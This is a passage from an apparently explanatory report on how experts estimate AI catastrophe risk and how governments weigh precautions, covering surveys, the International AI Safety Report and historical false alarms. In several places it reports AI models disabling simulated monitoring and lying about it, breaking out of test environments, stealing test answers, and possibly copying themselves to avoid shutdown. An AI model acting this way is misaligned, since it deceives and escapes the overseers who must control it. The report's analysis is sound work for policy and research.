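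The scale probably explains part of this. When people aren't sure how to divide 100 points among boxes, they tend to start with equal shares and adjust too little, which psychologists call partition dependence. With five boxes, an equal share is 20%. The team could have tested this by giving half of the panel a scale that split the top level into three, with extinction as one of the three. If the scale had no effect, both halves would have given the same total probability to more than a million deaths.

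Combining the risks gives another reason for doubt. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave only a 62% chance that an event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The risks in the Delphi study overlap, and the team warns readers not to combine them this way. But the overlap would have to be large to reconcile the two panels' estimates.

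Recruitment may have raised the figures too. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. All but three of the 272 had at least two years' experience working on AI risk. They presumably know the subject well, but people who think a risk is negligible seldom spend years working on it.

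One result counts against the idea that specialists simply exaggerate the risks they study. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all 272 experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, but 20th in severity as rated by those who claimed expertise in it. The team published its data and acknowledges that its experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters. The study is more useful for comparing risks than for its probability estimates.

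### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to identify evidence that could settle their disagreement, whereas participants in a Delphi study don't have to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an eight-week collaboration in the spring of 2023.

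The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were all specialists, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Everyone read background material and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of their disagreement doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

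At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many of those who had changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement.

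The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. A hypothetical crux is whether independent testers will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The answer could narrow the gap between people's estimates.

| | Worried participant | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find this | 80% | 10% | |
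| Chance of catastrophe, estimated today | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points |
| Estimate if testers find it | 24% | 1% | 23 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 4% | 0.02% | 4 points |

If the two participants' average of 45% is the right probability for the finding, the expected gap in 2030 is 0.45 × 23 + 0.55 × 4, or about 12.6 points. The gap would shrink by more than a third, mostly because the worried participant would become less worried if there were no such finding.

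The real cruxes were much weaker. One of the best would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. A question about copying and shutdown, similar to the one in the example, was among the strongest. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to such a finding than anything the participants had seen in 2023, though stealing test answers is different from resisting shutdown. Questions about AI's near-term effect on the economy, though often debated, mattered little.

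Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

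The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So part of the dispute is about timing and which outcomes to count. A newspaper that quoted only the sceptics' 0.12% would make them sound far less concerned than they were.

The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the remaining disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that humans wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

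A reader of the institute's post defended the worried group by pointing out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. Another replied that this doesn't make the theory reliable, and that an argument probably isn't good enough if it doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records. The second reader is partly right, but superforecasters have also badly underestimated AI progress, so their skepticism is weaker evidence than it would be on a subject they had forecast well.

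One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following well-informed colleagues can be sensible, but it also means that each group's 11 answers provide less evidence than 11 independent answers would.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read publications from April 2025 have come to represent opposing camps. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence follows within months. In one of its two endings, AI exterminates humanity. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly.

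In July 2025, members of both camps attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) then listed 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

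The agreement depends on a distinction between existing AI and "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Both camps consider AI a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and both accept that its arrival within ten years would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether that is likely. "AI 2027" argues that automated research could produce strong AGI quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on slow feedback from the real world.

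Both camps nonetheless agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agree that independent auditors should regularly examine frontier models and that governments should watch for companies improving AI rapidly in secret. They disagree about whether such controls would hold against a superhuman AI.

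The joint statement is more useful to a legislator than a pooled probability would be, because it identifies precautions that make sense to both sides. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. An average of the two would describe a future that neither side expects.

Opponents can agree and still be wrong. When Kapoor and colleagues published the statement on 12 November 2025, they all expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Ten months later OpenAI's model solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the forecast was already wrong for mathematics. "AI 2027" had meanwhile moved its median dates for strong AGI two to four years later, to between 2030 and 2035. That change deserves credit because "AI 2027" is famous for an earlier date, but the events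 of 2026 make the revision look premature.

### How climate scientists word their uncertainty

An official assessment has to describe the state of a whole field, including its disagreements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, has the best-known rules for doing this. Its authors use two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how well the studies agree. Likelihood expresses a probability in words that have fixed meanings:

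| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC can report low confidence without stating a likelihood. In 2021, it projected that with very high emissions the sea would likely rise by 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. It also said, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because scientists don't understand the ice sheets well enough. This is a good model for reporting the risk of an AI catastrophe, which is also severe and poorly understood. Readers learn that the danger is possible and why nobody can estimate its likelihood well.

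Fixed meanings help only if readers know them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people who read IPCC sentences took "very likely" to mean well below 90%. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the problem.

The IPCC's process also seems to lean towards understatement. In 2013 the historian Naomi Oreskes and three colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear looking alarmist more than being too cautious. Sea-level rise and Arctic ice loss had both been near or above the upper end of earlier projections. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range, for instance, left out any future acceleration of ice flow because the scientists had no good way to estimate it. Government delegates can also weaken the summary, because they approve it line by line.

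The IPCC has also overstated risks. The same 2007 assessment claimed, without a proper scientific basis, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the panel later withdrew the claim. But that was one badly checked sentence, whereas the understatement came from the panel's normal procedure.

Official reports on AI could understate or overstate the danger. The panels that write them probably also face pressure to agree on something undramatic, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to become specialists in its risks. These biases push in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

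### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. It began at an international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition, came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed. Kapoor was one of the writers, and the senior advisers included Narayanan, Hinton and Russell, so people with very different views of the danger took part. The writers had full control over the text, so it did not need line-by-line approval from governments, as the IPCC's summaries do.

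According to Bengio and colleagues, an advisory panel with members from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development commented on the draft. The published list of countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Several of those companies did review the draft, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

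The report says that losing control of AI depends on three conditions: AI must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The report concluded that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

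The official wording about experts' views has changed with each edition:

- In 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme failures of control "highly contentious" and cautioned that expert opinion "cannot replace research".
- In 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described three groups of experts, who considered loss of control implausible, likely, or modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention.
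- In 2026, the experts who considered it likely no longer appeared as a separate group. The new wording contrasts those who find it implausible with those who find it likely enough to merit attention.

A reader can't tell whether opinion changed or only the wording did. None of these passages gives the number of experts who hold each view, so "some" could mean three people or half the field. The 2026 edition also gives no probability or IPCC-style confidence level for loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the sentence about three groups, so its appearance in both documents reflects a single judgement.

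CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* offers an alternative to both vague words and a single number, using two measures called belief and plausibility. In its example, one side of a six-sided die definitely has a star and three others might. The belief that a star will come up is then 1/6, and its plausibility is 4/6. Applied to AI, belief would measure how far the evidence supports loss of control, and plausibility how far the evidence is compatible with it. A large gap between the two would show how little people know. Someone would still have to judge how much the evidence supports, and a legislator choosing how much to spend might still need a single number.

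People who care most about present harms have reason to complain about the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI. They kept fraud, sexual images made without consent, and lost jobs, and they refer readers to a separate UN scientific panel for broader concerns. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records that the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. This division of labour is sensible, but a minister who reads only one of the two reports may get a distorted picture.

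Sceptics can also object that the chair, Bengio, has campaigned on the danger of AI for years and founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI without goals of its own. The report includes that approach among the research directions it describes. But it makes only cautious claims about loss of control, and the contributors' disagreements make it unlikely that he dictated the conclusions.

Someone who expects a catastrophe can make the opposite complaint, that the report is too mild. It recommends no policies, and extinction appears mainly as an outcome that some experts find plausible. Its evidence also stops in December 2025. It reported that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and that their time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, METR had found that time horizons were doubling about twice as fast. The break-ins of July 2026 happened too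 late to be included. A government that relied on the February text in November would have had an outdated description of the technology.

### Rules for the next panel

A panel should publish its members' interests. The Delphi study's paper discloses that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and that two of the paper's authors work there. But it mentions only in general terms that some panellists may hold positions at organisations with a stake in AI. The team could have compared the answers of panellists with and without such positions, as long as the groups were large enough to keep individuals anonymous. Only nine participants reported working at a frontier AI company, which may have been too few.

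An AI panel that excluded company insiders altogether would lose what they know about unreleased models. When the World Health Organization's cancer agency judges whether a substance causes cancer, it can invite a specialist with a conflict of interest to share knowledge, but the specialist does not draft the text or take part in the final evaluation. An AI panel could hear from Anthropic's engineers on the same terms.

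Expert panels should report how much their members disagree and why. When advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration vote on a drug, each member's vote goes on the public record, and members usually explain it. The organisers of the International AI Safety Report could ask each of its more than 100 contributors to estimate the probability of loss of control by a stated date, and publish all the answers. The result would still depend on whom they had invited, but readers could tell whether "some" meant a handful of contributors or a majority. If contributors answered both before and after their discussions, readers could also see whether anyone had changed their mind.

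The experts' estimates should also be kept separate from judgements about what society ought to tolerate, on which specialists have no special authority. In a footnote, the Delphi team describes its 10% line as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. In the discussion, the team argues that many risk-management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe as "intolerable", and it calls for urgent action. Someone can accept the estimate and reject the recommendation, for instance because they think the precautions would cost too much.

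A panel on AI also needs a way to correct its conclusions between reports. Bengio's team issued two short updates in late 2025, which is faster than the IPCC's cycle of five to seven years. The team could also announce in advance which events would make it reconsider a conclusion. An obvious example would have been a model breaking out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

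## The costs of overestimating and underestimating the danger

A panel can tell a government how likely a catastrophe is, but the government still has to decide whether to act. It may mistakenly act against a danger that doesn't exist (a false alarm) or fail to act against a real one (a missed warning).

Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. Suppose a regulator hears warnings about 100 new products, ten of which are dangerous. If it acts only on strong evidence, it restricts five of the dangerous products and three of the 90 harmless ones. If it also acts on weaker evidence, it restricts nine of the dangerous products and 27 of the harmless ones. The second policy restricts four more dangerous products and 24 more harmless ones, so it is better only if missing a dangerous product does more than six times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. The regulator has to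 decide with the tests it has, although a more accurate test would reduce both errors.

Even afterwards, people often can't tell whether someone overestimated or underestimated the danger. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, people who take precautions against it will find 19 times out of 20 that they didn't need them. Their precautions could still have been sensible, as fire insurance is for a house that never burns down.

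### When a precaution is worth its price

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the expected loss. Without it, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C and still face an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. The precaution is worth taking when

C + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C ÷ (rL).

If a precaution costs $100 billion and would remove a fifth of a $50 trillion loss, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of that loss is above 1% (0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 50), in trillions of dollars). If the precaution costs $1 trillion, the probability must be above 10%.

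A loss of $50 trillion is a little under half of what the world produces in a year, so it would be a disaster, but far less bad than extinction. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion, without counting anyone else.

| Loss | Fraction removed | Threshold if the precaution costs $100 billion | Threshold if it costs $1 trillion |
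|---|---|---|---|
| $50 trillion | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| $50 trillion | 1% | 20% | Never worth it |
| $3,400 trillion | 20% | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| $3,400 trillion | 1% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of near-extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both groups should want the trillion-dollar precaution if it removes a fifth of the risk of losing every American. If it removes only 1% of that risk, the specialists should barely favor it and the superforecasters should reject it. People may therefore agree about a particular law despite having different estimates of p(doom), or disagree about it despite sharing an estimate because they differ on whether the law would work.

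The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) did a more elaborate version of this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He was struck that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. By the same reasoning, for an American whose life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

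Jones's main case assumes that the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, spending at least 1% of output was justified in 65% of the runs and spending nothing was best in 33%. Spending nothing is also best if the risk in the main case is 0.1% instead of 1%.

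The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that such spending is justified. For example, he treated every risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely. His weakest assumption is how much risk a dollar removes, which nobody has measured. One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year, and it's hard to see how AI safety research could use that much money well at short notice. But the model shows that someone who cares only about people alive today, and puts the risk at 1%, can have good reason to spend a lot.

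### What the formula leaves out

A government can often wait for better evidence, but the formula only compares acting now with never acting. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance that it carries none. The overall risk is 12%, which is above the 10% threshold for the trillion-dollar precaution, so under the formula, the government should act. On average, acting now gains 0.12 × $10 trillion − $1 trillion, or $200 billion.

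Suppose that a year of research would reveal which kind of technology AI is. A government that waits pays for the precaution only if the research shows it's needed, and gains 0.3 × (0.4 × $10 trillion − $1 trillion), or $900 billion on average. Waiting is much better, as long as the catastrophe can't happen that year and the precaution works just as well later. If the delay cuts the share of the loss that the precaution prevents from 20% to 5%, the government gains nothing by waiting.

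Irreversibility can be a reason to take precautions early or to hold back from them. Extinction is irreversible, and so is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall every copy. Jones cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman finding that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology more slowly when its harms can't be undone. But some precautions are hard to undo too, since a government that takes control of all advanced AI to keep people safe may not give it back.

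Any harm the precaution does also belongs in C, along with the money spent on it. A slowdown that reduced the world's output by 1% for a year would cost more than $1 trillion, even if it needed no public spending. The International AI Safety Report calls the decision about when to act an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed.

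People also disagree about L, the size of the loss. Someone who counts only the living will estimate a much smaller loss than someone who counts everyone who might ever be born, and no experiment can settle which is right. Since the threshold is C ÷ (rL), a person whose estimate of L is a thousand times larger will act on a probability a thousand times smaller.

### What each error would cost with AI

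The most obvious harm from a false alarm about AI is delay. If AI would have led to a medicine that saves 100,000 lives a year, a needless two-year slowdown would result in 200,000 deaths. The victims would be hard to identify because the medicine didn't exist when they died. Jones mentions a surprising finding from his earlier work that people could rationally accept quite a large risk of extinction from AI if it also made them live much longer.

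False alarms could also concentrate power if they lead to rules that let only a few companies or a government build the strongest models. They also reduce trust in later warnings. Coxon told 100 million people in posts that the builders of AI fear it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If that hasn't happened by 2031, some of those people will be slower to believe the next warning, even if it is better supported. Warnings about extinction could draw attention away from present harms as well, though the evidence that they do is weak.

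Missing a real warning would leave people unprepared. Alignment research, training auditors and negotiating a treaty all take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may finish too late. It will have even less time if AI systems are designing their successors by then. Survivors of most disasters can learn from the mistake and rebuild, but nobody would survive extinction, and people who had permanently lost control of AI couldn't act on what they had learned.

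The worst missed warning does more harm than an ordinary false alarm, but whether a precaution is worth taking also depends on how likely each error is and how well the precaution works. A precaution that doesn't work does all the harm of a false alarm without preventing any.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation often say that governments overreact to imaginary dangers. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked this by collecting 88 supposed examples and comparing each with the scientific evidence. For Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, an example counts only if a government took regulatory action against the risk and later research gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not real. The list at the end of their chapter breaks down like this:

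| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

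The other three genuine false alarms were the American swine flu programme of 1976, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting in 1971 against a corn disease that did little damage that year. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings.

Most of the 88 cases come from a few works whose writers thought society was overreacting to risks, so the list consists of alarms that somebody wanted to discredit. These include global warming and second-hand smoke, where the critics were badly wrong. The study is good evidence that people who cry "false alarm" are often mistaken, but 4 out of 88 is not the share of all warnings that turn out to be false. That share might be very different in a random sample, which would include many warnings that everyone has forgotten because nothing happened.

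The definition also excludes some harmful scares. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, many British parents stopped vaccinating their children. Large studies found no link, but the scare isn't among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. The definition would leave out an AI scare that led people to refuse a useful medical program for the same reason.

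The number of false alarms depends mostly on the 32 unsettled cases. If all of them proved harmless and governments had acted on each one, 36 of the 88 cases would be false alarms. The list of real risks is also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and his colleagues called some risks real when nobody had shown any harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The list includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that American regulators consider safe in food.

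Another weakness of the claim that missed warnings are more common is how the examples were collected. The European Environment Agency published the chapter in a series about missed warnings, and the first volume covered only those cases. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but found none of them suitable. Collecting examples of one error and then searching for the other does not show how often each occurs.

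Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms are rare partly because regulators try so hard to avoid them, and that this leads regulators to miss real dangers. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for much more precaution. A regulator that demands strong evidence, like the one in the example of 100 products, will raise few false alarms. We can't tell from its record how many it would raise if it acted on weak evidence, which is what many warnings about AI ask governments to do.

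### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that power stations, banks and lifts might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999, but hardly anything went wrong. By then Americans had spent about $100 billion on preventing failures, and estimates of worldwide spending range from $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?*.

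People often cite the Y2K repairs as successful prevention that looked like a false alarm. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the spending was necessary. But the committee was to some extent evaluating its own work, and it was surprised by how little went wrong in countries that had prepared much less.

The best evidence that much of the Y2K spending was unnecessary comes from countries that prepared late. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, less than 11 months before the deadline, and British advisers told travellers to avoid the country. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done nothing. Quiggin (2005) concludes in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted, and that organisations should have fixed only their most critical systems in advance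 and repaired the others after they failed.

The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that software companies sent their repairs around the world, so those who did the work protected those who did nothing. Quiggin had considered a similar argument and asked why, if so, Australia didn't wait for other countries' repairs as Italy did. Waiting might have been cheaper for Australia, but somebody had to write the repairs first. His stronger point is that shared repairs don't explain why the chips in lifts and factory equipment kept working, since people supposedly had to check those one by one.

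In early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips to fail, but by the last quarter of the year tests suggested that only 0.001% would. So the bug was probably a real fault in old financial and administrative software that people repaired in time, but a false alarm about almost everything else.

Quiggin thinks the overreaction lasted because of how organisations assign blame. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and all the blame if something did. A manager who recommended checking everything was safe either way, since they could attribute a quiet New Year to the checks. Someone who campaigns against AI catastrophe is in a similar position, because they can always count survival as a success. At an AI company the incentives can be the opposite, because a manager who delays a product loses sales immediately and may never be able to show that the delay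 prevented anything.

### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 a new kind of flu infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. Vaccine manufacturers were about to slaughter the roosters they needed to produce fertilised eggs, which would have delayed a vaccine by months. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

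The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. By December, doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, among vaccinated people. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. The government stopped the programme and later paid $83 million to people who said the vaccine had harmed them.

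The outcome alone doesn't make the decision a bad one. The programme's budget was $137 million, and the flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion and 70,000 lives. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar financial loss, the programme was worth funding when the chance of a pandemic was above $137 million ÷ (0.5 × $7 billion), or about 4%. Adding roughly $100 million for the lawsuits raises that threshold to about 7%. Sencer and Millar (2006) still defend the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, arguing that overreacting is better when lives are at stake. Both had helped to run the programme, and Sencer lost his job as head of the Center for Disease Control soon after it ended.

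The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but a member of the government's advisory committee had suggested a third choice, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the flu reappeared. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for a later health secretary, favoured something similar. They point out in the National Academies' *Reflections*, a chapter of that review, that only the decision to make the vaccine was urgent, because of the eggs. The government could have announced that vaccination would begin after, for example, a second outbreak of a certain size. The risk was that the flu would spread faster than the vaccine, as it had in 1957. Some state officials claimed afterwards that they could have vaccinated people within two months.

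Another committee member's reasoning shows how the programme became so hard to stop. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, he imagined a table with four boxes, covering a pandemic or no pandemic, each with or without a vaccination programme. Public health suffered only in the box with a pandemic and no programme. He assumed that a false alarm would do no harm, which the cases of Guillain-Barré disproved.

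Officials also refused to say how likely a pandemic was, calling it a strong possibility of unknown probability. This left them with no estimate to lower when reassuring evidence arrived. In a British test that summer, four of six volunteers developed only mild symptoms, but the programme went ahead. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking at the start which evidence would change the plan, and what the new plan would be. People who are reluctant to give a p(doom) could answer those questions instead.

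### Asbestos

British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. A government study in 1930 found that many people who had worked with it for years had scarred lungs, and by 1960 researchers had linked it to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer that is nearly always fatal. Britain regulated the dust in some factories from the early 1930s but didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

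Mesothelioma usually appears decades after someone breathes in asbestos fibres, so more than 2,000 people a year in Britain were still dying of it long after the country banned asbestos. Millions of people had already inhaled the dust by the time there were enough deaths to convince everyone of the danger. Manufacturers had a reason to ask for more proof, and each year they waited led to more deaths that nobody could later prevent.

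People who worry about AI can fairly say that waiting for conclusive evidence has been disastrous before. But the comparison is limited, because the inspectors of 1898 had seen sick workers, and nobody has seen an AI system take permanent control of anything. The break-ins of 2026 are somewhat like the early lung cases, since they show that models can do damage nobody intended, but they don't show how much worse the damage could get.

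### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is meant to prevent another disaster like asbestos. Under its mild form, which governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This fits well with the threshold formula, which can justify acting on a 1% chance. A stronger form requires whoever wants to introduce a new technology to prove that it is safe.

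The precautionary principle is part of European Union law. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames opposition to it on businesses that would bear the short-term costs and on scientists who demand too much proof of harm. Both kinds of opponent exist, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also raises a serious philosophical objection. He argues that the strong form of the principle forbids everything, because precautions have risks too. A rule against releasing an AI model without proof that it is safe would also forbid delaying the model without proof that the delay will cause no deaths.

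Nitrites, which manufacturers add to bacon and ham, can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. A rule that forbade any risk would forbid both using nitrites and removing them. In 1978 American regulators avoided this problem by ordering producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that nitrite levels in cured meat fell to a fifth of what they were before, and that the meat was still protected against botulism.

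Narayanan and Kapoor say that a government must justify restricting people, whereas the strong precautionary principle requires an AI company to justify exposing people to danger. Nobody can currently prove that a superintelligence would be safe or that it would be disastrous, so a legislator who adopts either rule has largely decided the outcome before hearing any evidence.

MacGillivray (2019) defends the ideal that risk assessors should keep their values out of their assessments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright, in *reply to MacGillivray*, answer that scientists can't escape inductive risk, because they can never rule out error when they draw conclusions from evidence. Even if that is right, experts should say when they have raised an estimate to be on the safe side. Suppose an expert believes the risk is 2% but reports 5%, and a legislator, also wanting to be safe, halves the threshold for taking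 a precaution from 8% to 4%. The precaution goes ahead, though it wouldn't have if only one of them had been cautious.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can justify acting on a small probability, an enormous loss can seem to justify acting on a minuscule one. Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a story based on an idea of Yudkowsky's. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to come back the next day with a huge reward. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but the mugger raises the reward until even a one in a quadrillion chance of getting it is worth more, on average, than the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

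The threshold formula can be exploited in the same way. Suppose L includes ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, at $10 million each. A trillion-dollar precaution that removes a fifth of the risk is then worth taking if the chance of extinction is above one in 20 billion. Hardly anyone could be sure that a danger is less likely than that, so anyone with a frightening story could demand a trillion dollars. Price's reply to Nature, that a worse disaster must be more improbable before people can ignore it, leads to the same result if nobody sets a limit.

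People can use the same trick to argue against slowing down AI. Slowing down might leave people without the technology to stop some other disaster. If that raises the chance of extinction by more than one in 20 billion, then by the same arithmetic, slowing down is the wrong choice. Nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities well enough to compare them, so the formula can't be used to decide whether to slow down.

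Some philosophers propose ignoring all probabilities below a cut-off. The cut-off is hard to choose, and a large risk can be divided into many small ones that each fall below it. Others would cap how much any outcome can count, but this implies that, past some point, saving more lives hardly matters.

An estimate of several per cent doesn't need any of these solutions. People reasonably insure against house fires that are less likely than that. The superforecasters' 0.38% is also far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Jones reaches his high spending figures with a risk of 1% and without counting future generations. His main case recommends spending nothing when the risk falls to 0.1%, so his argument doesn't justify spending on every risk, however small.

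The objection can return in two ways. First, the researchers who answered "5%" may have meant only that they couldn't rule the danger out. If so, the case for acting may depend on the size of L after all.

The objection can also apply when r is tiny, even if p is not, because what matters is the chance that the precaution prevents a catastrophe, which is p × r. If extinction is 5% likely and a proposed law would remove a millionth of that risk, the law has a one in 20 million chance of making the difference. A small contribution to a big effort can still be sensible, as one sandbag is when there are enough others to hold back a flood. But someone has to show that the whole effort would work.

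Some arguments rely on enormous stakes to outweigh a tiny probability, a pattern known as Pascal's mugging. A legislator can test for this by counting only people alive today and asking whether the precaution is still worthwhile. If it is worthwhile only when the count includes quadrillions of people who don't exist yet, the legislator should be suspicious.

### Measures worth taking on both views

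Some precautions against losing control of AI are useful even if that never happens. If a measure has other benefits worth B, the threshold becomes (C − B) ÷ (rL). When B is larger than C, the threshold is negative, and the measure is worth taking whatever one's estimate of p(doom).

| Measure | Use if AI stays under control | Use if it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Securing test environments and model weights | Prevents theft and accidental break-ins | Makes it harder for a model to escape or copy itself |
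| Reporting serious incidents | Reveals fraud, dangerous advice and faulty products | Gives early signs that models are evading their developers |
| Testing by outsiders before release | Shows customers whether a product works | Can find dangerous abilities while few people have access |
| Repairing flaws in important software | Protects it from criminals | Leaves an AI system fewer ways in |
| Keeping manual controls for power grids and hospitals | Helps during ordinary failures | Lets people switch off an AI system and carry on |

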